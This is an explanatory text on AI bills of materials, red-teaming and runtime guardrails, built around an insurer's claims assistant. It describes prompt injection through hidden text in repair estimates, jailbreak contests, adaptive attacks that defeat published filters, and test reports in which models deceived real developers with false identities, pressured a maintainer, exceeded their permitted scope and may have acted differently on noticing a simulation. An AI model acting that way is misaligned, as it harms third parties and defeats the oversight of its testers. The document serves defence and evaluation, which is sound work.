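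A hash from the vendor wouldn't help much, because the insurer has no file to compare it with. Spoczynski and colleagues mention that a provider could serve a smaller model than it claims, presumably to save money. The insurer's bill of materials would look the same if that happened, or if the vendor replaced the model without notice.

Like CISA, the Institute recommends recording such gaps explicitly as "known unknowns". The insurer's managers can then see how much they are taking on trust and perhaps choose a more open vendor. But they won't have that choice if every model good enough for the job has the same gaps.

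Another option is to ask the vendor about a specific concern instead of requesting the full list. In the memo's example, a European company that wants to avoid data collected without privacy protection could accept a certificate or an outside assessment rather than demand every source. The insurer could similarly ask whether a particular poisoned dataset went into the model, and the vendor could answer without revealing anything else. The insurer would have to trust the vendor, but the memo says that contract law and laws against false claims make a false answer less likely if the requirements are clear enough. Hardware records like those of Atlas might eventually provide better evidence, but only if vendors adopt them.

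Mondaq's *AI Bills Of Materials (AI-BOMs) And Model Provenance*, a legal advice article for manufacturers, recommends a contract that gives the buyer an AI bill of materials at the start, updates when the model changes, and rights to audit the vendor and preserve evidence. This is sensible for a large manufacturer, but an insurer that wants help with windscreen claims will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

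The Institute's memo also notes that a buyer can easily tell whether a bill exists and has the right format, and that a difference between the bill and the product could be a breach of contract. In the Hugging Face study, all 97,940 bills had the right structure, but 59,398 of them listed no datasets. So besides requiring the right format, a contract would have to list the fields the vendor must fill in and make the vendor responsible for errors.

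### Supply and demand

The Institute wants governments to work on both problems together. On the supply side, vendors, customers and researchers would agree on a short list of fields that suppliers can realistically fill in. The Institute's draft law lists 21 fields for them to consider, less than half as many as the G7's list. Friedman told Infosecurity Magazine that he liked a lot of the G7's clusters but found many of them hard to measure or to define consistently across organisations.

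Government contracts would at first require suppliers only to keep an inventory of their own components and answer questions about it. The payment-card industry already has a similar rule for software. The government would later require full bills of materials on a timetable. The draft allows 540 days to settle the list and another 180 to write it into purchasing rules, about two years in all.

The memo explains that a list may remain an academic exercise if no customer asks for it, and that a requirement without an agreed list would leave vendors filling in a different form for each customer. Requiring only internal records would also mean taking suppliers' word that the records exist.

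The plan is plausible because buyers with large budgets can change what vendors disclose, but it's untested for AI. Meanwhile, laws on ordinary software provide some pressure. According to TechTarget, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to include SBOMs in their technical documentation by 11 December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of global turnover. The EU's AI Act requires documentation of training data for some systems, but the Institute notes that it doesn't specifically require an AI bill of materials.

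The insurer can keep good bills for its own work without waiting for any of this. Trade secrecy is no reason to withhold details from its own records, and the people who fill in the fields work for the company that will need them. In the search for models descended from the fraud ring's claims, the insurer's own staff had created every link that mattered. Even with a hosted base model, they could record which claims they sent to the vendor for fine-tuning.

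## What AI red-teaming tests and what its results mean

An AI bill of materials lists the parts of the insurer's claims assistant, but it doesn't show how those parts will behave when a claimant sends in a dishonest letter. Someone has to test that by sending the assistant dishonest letters.

NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines the practice as systematic testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often alongside its developers in a controlled setting. Almost any organised test fits this definition, since it doesn't require testers to act like attackers. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* adds that dedicated teams usually do the work with "adversarial methods", and it counts harmful or discriminatory outputs among the flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) attributes a similarly worded definition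 to President Biden's executive order on AI.

### Two activities under one name

People use "AI red-teaming" for two rather different activities: attacking a whole system to break its security, and provoking a model into producing something harmful.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an example of the first. In July 2025, testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They found two conventional software vulnerabilities and at first thought no attacker could exploit them. The testers then combined these flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent itself, and the whole chain worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer remotely for that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. A team that tested only the software,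 or only the model, would probably have missed this attack.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, uses the term in the second way. Its *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* describes "attacking" a model with a range of prompts to see whether it can generate harmful content. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, thousands of people tried to make eight language models produce bad outputs, such as a confident wrong answer to a maths problem. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* objects that this kind of testing is closer to stress testing than to red-teaming in the older sense. Testing with prompts also leaves out model theft, data poisoning and every AI system that doesn't take written prompts.

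OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers both activities. It divides the work into model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure assessment and runtime behaviour analysis. According to *Implementing GenAI Red Teaming*, Resilient Cyber's summary of the guide, testers should consider the people a failure affects as well as the attacker.

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which dates from 2018, defines the method more strictly. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes red-teaming as emulating real-world attacks against complete systems, but it also includes harm that nobody intended. In one operation, the team asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without giving their genders, ran each prompt 50 times and counted the men and women. The test seems worthwhile, but it barely fits the term "red-teaming"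 because nobody was attacking anything.

For the insurer, the first kind of red-teaming tests whether a claimant can get money they aren't owed, and the second tests whether the assistant might write something cruel to a bereaved customer. A team that is good at one may be poor at the other, so the insurer should say which it wants before hiring a team.

### Penetration tests, benchmarks and scans

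A penetration tester looks for exploitable weaknesses in an agreed network or program. At the insurer, the tester might try to break into the payment server. A red-teamer also tries to get the assistant to make an improper payment while every password and lock works as intended. In practice the two jobs overlap. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing product with an outdated component that let an attacker reach internal resources using a specially made video file. The flaw had nothing to do with the AI, and a good penetration tester would have looked for it, but Microsoft's AI red team found it.

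A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of tasks so people can compare the scores, but it can only measure kinds of harm that its designers thought of. A red team changes its approach as it learns, which makes its results harder to compare but lets it find failures nobody had listed. Its successful attacks can later become a benchmark.

Model scanning looks for malicious code in a file, whereas red-teaming examines what the running model does. Peterson (2025), who works in marketing for an AI security company, explains this distinction clearly in *AI Model Scanning vs. AI Red Teaming*, but claims that a scan gives a definitive answer of "safe or unsafe". This overstates how reliable scans are, given how much scanners disagreed about the same 84 malicious files in the tests by Kellas and colleagues and by Ali and Case.

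### A campaign against the claims assistant

Suppose the insurer gives two security specialists and a claims handler three weeks to attack the assistant. They start with threat modelling, as the insurer did when it planned the pipeline. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend choosing the harm first and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it, because this makes the findings more likely to matter in the real world.

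The team chooses three harms: a payment the claimant isn't owed, a letter that reveals another claimant's medical details, and an insulting or unfair letter. For the first two, the attacker is a policyholder who can send documents but has no access to the insurer's machines. An honest claimant could also receive an insulting or unfair letter, so some of the test letters to the insurer should contain no attack.

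Next they agree the scope. (OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* puts this before identifying the threats, but most teams will alternate between the two.) The scope includes the document intake, the search over policy documents, the model, its filters and the payment tool, but not the bank, the insurer's staff or real customers' records. The team attacks a copy of the assistant with made-up claims and a payment tool that moves no real money. It records the model's hash, the system prompt, the filter settings and the payment limit, because its results will apply only to that combination.

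The team also has to decide how much to tell the testers. A real claimant sees only the insurer's letters, so testers who see only those would give the most realistic result. Testers who can read the system prompt and the list of tools will find more faults in three weeks, and an insider or a lucky guesser might know as much. The insurer could reasonably give testers this information and say so in the report, because they will then succeed more often than an ordinary claimant would.

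Testers begin manually. They write claims, estimates and complaints, see how the assistant responds and adjust the next document. Microsoft's team found that simple techniques often work as well as or better than mathematically optimised attacks, which usually need full access to the model. The claims handler helps because she knows what a plausible repair estimate looks like and which clauses people argue about.

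Automated tools then try more attacks. Microsoft's PyRIT is an open-source framework for building attacks towards a chosen goal. It supplies collections of prompts, rewrites them in other forms, uses one language model to attack another over several messages, and scores the replies. Garak, an open-source tool from NVIDIA, sends a model many stored or generated probes for known weaknesses, runs detectors over the answers and reports a failure rate for each probe. Garak is quick to set up and useful for checking the base model. PyRIT takes more work but suits a specific goal, such as causing an improper payment. With either tool, testers must define which payments are improper.

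The team must define success before it starts, or it will be tempted to count near misses. For payments, a program can compare the payment log with the correct outcome of each made-up claim. For leaks, it can search the letters for planted details of fictional people. Insults and unfairness need human judges. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that language models are adequate judges for simple matters, such as whether a text contains hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields like medicine. The results might look like this:

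| Attacker's goal | Attempts | Successes | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment the claimant isn't owed | 200 | 6 | A program reading the payment log |
| Another claimant's medical details | 300 | 0 | A program searching for planted details |
| An insulting or unfair letter | 150 | 9 | Two claims handlers, who disagreed about 4 others |

Severity depends on how much harm a successful attack does as well as how often attacks succeed. If 3% of attempts to obtain an improper payment succeed and each claim is limited to £200, an attempt costs the insurer £6 on average, which is tolerable unless somebody automates it. A single leaked medical report could be much worse, and the insurer can't undo the leak. Failures in letters also vary in severity, since a curt reply to a complaint about a scratched door matters less than a curt reply to a widow.

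The red team's report should let someone else repeat each successful attack. It should give the inputs, the configuration, the number of attempts, the failures as well as the successes, who or what judged the results, the severity of each finding and anything the team didn't have time to test. The insurer can then decide what to fix, and the team can rerun the same attacks after the fixes.

### How to read an attack success rate

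The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. Six improper payments in 200 attempts is a rate of 3%. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97⁵⁰).

The 3% success rate is uncertain, because six successes in 200 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 6% (95% confidence interval). An attacker with 50 attempts would therefore have roughly a 40% to 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The insurer can conclude from these results that it has a problem, but it can't tell how often it will lose money.

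The team's failure to obtain medical details in 300 attempts also doesn't show that such attacks can't succeed. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no successes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower ones. When no attempt succeeds, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 attempts without a success, which is one good reason to automate them.

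All of this assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true. Suppose all six improper payments came from one wording that the team tried ten times, and the other 190 attempts could not have worked. The average success rate is still 3%, but an attacker who knows that wording would succeed about 60% of the time.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Yet when the researchers repeated attacks that had already succeeded against the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. A low average success rate mostly means that good attacks are hard to find, and people can share them once they've found them.

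The quality of the attacks matters just as much when none succeed. The same researchers took attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and tried them on Claude Opus 4.5, where none worked. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. An insurer that tests a strong model with a stored set of old attacks may see none succeed because the attacks are weak. The statistical limit of 1% applies only to more attacks of the same kind.

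### What large tests have found

By October 2024, Microsoft's team had red-teamed over 100 products in more than 80 operations. One vision model usually refused a harmful request in writing but often complied when the same kind of request appeared as text inside an image. In another operation, the team chained several prompt injections to discover a product's internal functions, run them and extract private data. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that red teams should attack complete systems with simple methods first. Their advice comes from experience, but they report no success rates, and they chose which cases about their employer's products to publish.

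Two public competitions provide figures. Gray Swan, a company that hosts contests in attacking AI models, ran the first in March and April 2025. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and several model developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Participants tried to make agents with simulated tools break explicit rules, for example by leaking private records or buying something the user wasn't allowed to have. Dziemian and colleagues report a later contest on Gray Swan's platform that used only indirect prompt injection, so participants had to hide an instruction in an email, web page or file. For an attack to succeed in most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action without mentioning it in its reply to the user.

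| | First competition | Later competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, with 4 left out of the main results |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |
| Who judged | AI systems, with human experts from AISI for appeals | Programs that checked the agent's actions, and an automated judge that scored its reply |

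The similar rates in the two competitions are a coincidence, because the first counted every broken rule, while the second usually counted only harm that the agent also concealed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate in the second competition, at 8.5%. It took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also counted as concealed. The insurer would care about the 16%, because it loses the money whether or not the assistant mentions the payment.

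The choice of denominator can matter even more. The first competition's overall success rate is 12.7%, above the 3.4% in the table, apparently because the researchers divided by user sessions instead of attempts, and one session can contain many attempts. In the second competition, participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions instead of all attempts would give 12.8%. All of these percentages are correct, so a success rate is of little use unless its author says what counts as an attempt.

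The judges can also make mistakes. In the first competition, participants had reason to appeal when an automated judge wrongly rejected their attack, but not when it wrongly accepted one, so some false successes probably remain. In the second competition, the researchers based the passing mark for replies on experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data.

The figures for indirect attacks are the most relevant to the claims assistant. In the first competition, the average success rate was 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. For prohibited actions, which would include an improper payment, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. An insurer that tests only by typing into a chat window would miss attacks that arrive through the paperwork, which is the more dangerous route.

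The researchers then collected 4,700 attacks from the first competition and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. After ten attempts, most models broke them in close to 100% of scenarios. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the results show what a well-prepared attacker can do.

Participants in the second competition also had information that few criminals would have. They could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, though an attacker who can answer the agent's replies might do better. Several of the researchers work for companies whose models they tested, which is a possible conflict of interest, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

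Most of these models are now out of date. The organisers planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, lists further rounds up to August 2026. Neither competition found that more capable models were reliably harder to attack, so the insurer can't assume that an upgrade will solve the problem.

### A result belongs to one configuration

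In September 2026, AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The tests ran in a simulation before the model's public release, without the cyber classifiers that normally block requests and actions connected with hacking. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and zero for GPT-5.5.

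This rate differs in kind from the competition rates because the model was the attacker. AISI tested what the model would do to others while pursuing a task. In some runs, the model invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to post comments arguing against accurate security reviews.

The 29.2% attack rate shouldn't apply to customers who use GPT-6 Astra with the classifiers on. OpenAI's standard safeguards should block this behaviour, though AISI warns that preventing harm may also require isolation and monitoring. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, the model completed attacks only occasionally. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. AISI's main caveat is that the model may have behaved differently because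 it noticed signs of a simulation, so its attack rate in a real network could be higher or lower.

The comparison between models is more informative than any single rate, assuming AISI tested all three in the same way. It suggests that the newer model is more likely to do this without its filters. It doesn't show how well the filters work, because they were off.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes another AISI test, from December, in which GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12. By the same reasoning as for the 300 failures, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. The test conditions are a bigger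 limitation than the number of runs. The models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, one of Windows' main protections for passwords was off, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The result is strong evidence of the models' skill but much weaker evidence about what would happen at a company with a competent security team.

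Smaller differences in configuration can also change a result. In the competition with concealed attacks, the organisers turned off step-by-step reasoning for most models to treat them equally. When they later repeated successful attacks on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, 35% worked with reasoning off and 30% with it on. If the insurer tests its assistant with one setting and deploys it with another, its result of 6 in 200 no longer describes the deployed system.

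### When the test reaches real people

In 2026, several AI agents under test attacked other organisations' systems. In July, agents escaped one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems because a misconfigured test environment was connected to the internet.

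AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of such a failure. On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

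In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says several cases came close to causing harm, and avoiding it depended on vigilant people.

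The rate of about 8% (10 of 122) is a poor estimate, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, which led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed by permitted means. It is unclear whether the agents understood that the people they were deceiving were real.

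AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to let them download tools as a human attacker would, so none of the attacks involved an escape from the test environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to OpenAI, the task named the networks that were in scope and several that weren't, but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. He is right that the design was risky, and AISI admits that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and failed to revisit that decision quickly enough as newer ones became more capable.

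AISI has since promised tighter network controls, live monitoring that can block actions, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. The configuration error in the December test shows that careful testers still make mistakes, but it affected only the simulation because AISI ran the test without internet access.

The claims assistant is far less capable of hacking than Mythos 5, but its testers need similar precautions. The copy they attack should not be able to reach the bank, customers' email addresses or the open internet, and someone should be able to stop it immediately. These precautions matter even more if a language model runs the attack, as it may with PyRIT. An agent told to get a payment by any means could write to a real claims handler.

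### Is the term too loose to reassure anyone?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) examines recent industry cases and the research literature. It accepts red-teaming as a broad label for useful work, but argues that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". CSET notes that a law requiring "red-teaming" without defining it leaves companies to choose the definition.

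The criticism is fair, because under NIST's definition a company could spend an afternoon putting offensive questions to a chatbot in an organised way and truthfully say that it had red-teamed its product. Even the careful competitions defined success differently and used different denominators. Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves list standardisation as an open question.

But the loose definition matters much less when a red team finds something. Whatever the exercise is called, CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time, and OpenAI learned of two vulnerabilities. A claim that a team found nothing is harder to interpret, because its value depends on who looked, where and how hard. OpenAI made a similar point in September 2026, when it updated the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability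 across settings".

Common standards would help somewhat. OWASP has published criteria for judging AI red-teaming companies and tools, which should make it easier for buyers to recognise a superficial test. Even with such criteria, 300 failed attempts don't prove that a system is safe, and a company can follow a good procedure but use mediocre attackers.

If a vendor tells the insurer that independent experts have red-teamed its model, the insurer should ask which version they tested, which filters were on, what they knew, how many attempts they made, what they found and who judged the results. The vendor's claim provides very little evidence without these answers. A reply such as "no successes in 300 attempts, with the filters on, by testers who had read the system prompt" gives the insurer a figure it can use if it keeps the same filters on.

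## Turning red-team findings into runtime policy

The red team's report lists six improper payments in 200 attempts, and the insurer now has to prevent more of them. Changing the rules of the running system is usually faster than retraining the model. These rules, called runtime policy, are enforced while the system runs and limit what it may receive, output and do. A guardrail is a component that enforces such a rule, for example an input filter or a limit on a tool.

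An instruction in the system prompt isn't runtime policy in this sense. If the insurer writes there that the assistant must never make a payment before a clerk has agreed to it, the model will usually comply, but nothing stops the payment when it doesn't.

### What each kind of rule can stop

| Rule | Example at the insurer | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Set aside documents that seem to contain instructions | Familiar kinds of prompt injection | New wording |
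| Output filter | Hold letters that name another claimant | Leaks of known details, abusive language | Leaks in other words |
| Limit on tools and data | Let the assistant open only the current claimant's file | Any action outside the limit | Harm within the limit |
| Rate limit | Accept ten documents an hour from each policyholder | Flooding, rapid trial and error | An attack that works first time |
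| Human approval | Have a clerk release each payment | Actions that a careful person would question | Whatever deceives the clerk too |

OpenSSF places input validation, output filtering and access control at the model-serving stage. A filter has to recognise an attack to block it, but a limit on a tool works whatever caused the bad request. For example, a payment tool with a limit below £5,000 rejects a £5,000 payment whether the assistant requested it because of a hidden instruction, a backdoor or an honest mistake.

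Output filters work best when their developers know exactly what to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from models, learning from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Across nine set-ups and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held used ordinary program code to check each reply before delivery, and it had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The insurer could use a similar check to search outgoing letters for other claimants' names and policy numbers. That search would miss a description such as "the retired teacher in Leeds who hurt her back", which might be enough for a neighbour to recognise her.

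Human approval depends on attention, and a clerk who has released 200 correct payments in a row will probably release the next one without reading it. Someone also has to follow up when a rule blocks something, because a blocked payment may be the first sign of a fraud ring. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends monitoring AI applications for misuse and responding to security events.

### From a hidden instruction to a payment rule

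In one of the red team's findings, a repair estimate uploaded with a claim contained text that a human reader wouldn't see. After reading it, the assistant paid £180 on a claim that no clerk had accepted.

The insurer's engineers first *reproduce* the failure. They restore the configuration the red team recorded and upload the same file ten times, and the assistant pays six times. When they delete the hidden text and upload the file another ten times, the assistant never pays, so the text triggers the payment, though not every time.

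Next they look for the cause and find two faults. The model treated text in a document as an instruction, and the payment tool then carried out the request without checking it. Clerks are meant to accept each draft decision before any money moves, but that requirement exists only in the system prompt.

The insurer now has three possible remedies. One is to retrain the model on examples of such documents, but that would have to wait for the next quarterly run, and the model might learn to resist only the wordings in the examples. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a model that its developers had trained to resist injected instructions. A standard set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but attacks that the researchers adapted to the model succeeded 96% of the time.

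A filter for invisible text would take an afternoon to write, but it would flag many legitimate documents, because scanning software often puts a searchable copy of the words behind the page image. An attacker could also evade the filter by putting the instruction in small, visible print.

The third remedy is a permission change, in which the payment tool itself checks that a clerk has accepted the decision. This is the best choice here because it works however the attacker phrases the document, and it costs little because clerks already accept decisions. The engineers *write the rule*:

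```
when the assistant asks to pay an amount to a payee on a claim:
    find the latest decision on that claim

    if no clerk has accepted it:                    hold for a clerk
    else if the payee is not the accepted payee:    hold for a clerk
    else if paid so far + amount > accepted amount: hold for a clerk
    else if paid so far + amount > £200:            refuse
    else:                                           pay

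    record the request and the result
```

The rule runs in an ordinary program, so no wording in a document can change it. But it works only if the assistant has no other route to the bank and cannot mark a decision as accepted. The second condition is easy to overlook, because an assistant that drafts decisions probably has permission to edit the record that holds them.

The engineers then add the case to a *regression suite*, a collection of tests that they rerun whenever the system changes, such as when it gets a new prompt, model, search system, tool permission or guardrail. Braintrust (2026), a company that sells testing software, points out that a finding becomes useful for this only after someone defines the safe behaviour. In this case, the safe behaviour is that no money leaves without an accepted decision.

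One rerun isn't enough to show that a fix works. If an attack works 60% of the time, a system with no fix would still pass a single rerun 40% of the time, but it would pass ten in a row only about once in 10,000 times (0.4¹⁰). The suite also needs harmless cases, such as an honest estimate containing the sentence "please pay the garage directly", because otherwise the engineers could pass every test by blocking everything.

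Before enforcing the rule, the insurer runs it in *observation mode*, where it records what it would have done without doing it. Over two weeks, the rule checks 1,200 payment requests and would have held 30. Four were requests to pay a garage when the claim decision named the policyholder. The other 26 were for windscreen claims that clerks had settled by phone and entered in the system only that evening. The insurer can avoid these 26 holds by asking clerks to enter the decision first, which is safer than adding an exception for windscreens to the rule.

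The two-week observation period leaves the vulnerability open, which is a poor idea when the finding involves money. A clerk should release every payment by hand during that time, which takes 20 hours at a minute per payment.

Once the rule is in force, the red team attacks again with variants. It rewords the instruction, translates it, puts it in a picture and splits it between two documents. These attacks should enter by the same route as real claims, as in a worked example from OpenAI where red-team inputs pass through the same guardrails as users' questions. The team should also attack the rule itself, for instance by spreading a fraud over many small claims or trying to change the payee in the record.

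The most promising variant of the attack probably targets the clerk. Hidden text that can no longer trigger a payment may still make the assistant draft a persuasive case for one. The clerk's screen should therefore show the amount, the payee and the original documents alongside the assistant's summary, which the attacker may have influenced.

### What a filter costs

The payment rule checks a recorded fact, but most filters rely on estimates that can be wrong. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of designs for AI agents, lists false alarms as a drawback of scanning inputs for attacks.

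Attacks are rare, so most alerts will be false, as they were when Ali and Case scanned public models. Take a busy service with 1,000,000 requests a day, 100 of them malicious, and a filter that detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests:

Attacks flagged = 100 × 0.95 = 95

Harmless requests flagged = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Share of alerts that are real = 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

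Five attacks get through whether the service blocks everything the filter flags or has people review the alerts. Blocking turns away about 105 honest users for each attacker it stops. Reviewing the alerts at a minute each takes 168 hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts.

In a balanced test of 100 attacks and 100 harmless requests, the same filter would flag 95 attacks and one harmless request, so 99% of its alerts would be real. A buyer should therefore ask for the filter's false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic rather than its accuracy on a balanced test set.

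Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than raising the detection rate. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless requests instead of 1%, it would produce about 500 false alerts a day, and 16% of all alerts would be real. Perfect detection with a 1% false-alarm rate would leave the share of real alerts at 1%.

The insurer might receive 500 documents a day, so the original filter would raise about five false alarms a day, which one clerk can check in a morning. But if a real attack comes once a month, the clerk will have dismissed about 100 false alarms before seeing it.

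### A filter that red-teaming improved

The best-documented guardrails are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give information it should refuse to give) about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To build them, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. They had a language model generate examples of each kind and used them to train one classifier to check users' inputs and another to check the model's outputs as it writes them.

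In an automated test, the model refused 14% of new jailbreak attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them. The classifiers also made the model refuse another 0.38% of ordinary users' requests and added 23.7% to the cost of computing answers.

Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got it to answer all ten target questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model. However, the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version, so the 0.38% figure doesn't apply to the system these people attacked. In one apparent success, the classifier correctly flagged the output, but a programming error in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (pieces of words).

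*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's further attacks on the system. Some attackers split a forbidden question into pieces that looked harmless to the input classifier. Others had the model answer in code words, which the output classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the question. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together. This used 50% more computation, so they added a lighter check that passes only suspicious exchanges to the new classifier.

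In the final version, the cheap check is a probe, a small calculation on the numbers that the model produces internally while it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The table counts an attack as serious if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions:

| Version | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious attacks found | Ordinary requests refused |
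|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is impressive. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, which is much better evidence than a test set. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but their own version of the earlier design had a rate of only 0.073%. Against that rate the improvement is modest, and the two intermediate versions refused even less.

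The security gain is also less certain than it looks in the table. If the earlier design and the final version were equally easy to break, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable about 15% of the time. The tests also differed in their questions, rewards and underlying models. Expert testers outside the reward programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find jailbreaks for the two-stage version that worked across the target questions.

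In both papers, Anthropic reports on its own product. The papers cover users who ask for dangerous information, so their percentages don't apply to a repair estimate that contains a hidden instruction.

### Filters against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against attacks that predate it. Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere designed attacks for each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used automated methods that propose an attack, score the result and try again, along with a contest for more than 500 people. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

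Four of the 12 were filters, including the detector from Protect AI, the company behind the five pillars of MLSecOps. The table gives their results for prompt injection against an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of standard attacks | Success of adapted attacks | Attempts needed for a first success (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
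| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard looked perfect against the standard attacks, but it prevented the agent from doing nearly half its normal work, and most adapted attacks still got through. The median in the last column excludes cases where the search never succeeded, so it somewhat understates PIGuard's protection.

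These attackers could see the filter's score for each attempt, which a dishonest claimant could not. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the automated attacker learned only whether an attack had worked, which a fraudster can learn by checking a bank account, and it had six rounds to improve each attack. Against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker OpenAI model, the success rate with PIGuard still rose from zero to 28%. Against an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reached only 4.6%, so the underlying model matters a great deal.

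Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user's request is vague. With PIGuard on the GPT-4o-mini agent, the adapted attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the task fully, and 54.2% of the time when the user had left the choice of action to a document, as in "do everything on this list". In the second case, an injected instruction looks like part of the job, so the filter has nothing odd to detect. The insurer can reduce this risk for free by having its clerks ask the assistant to "draft a decision on this windscreen claim" rather than "deal with this letter".

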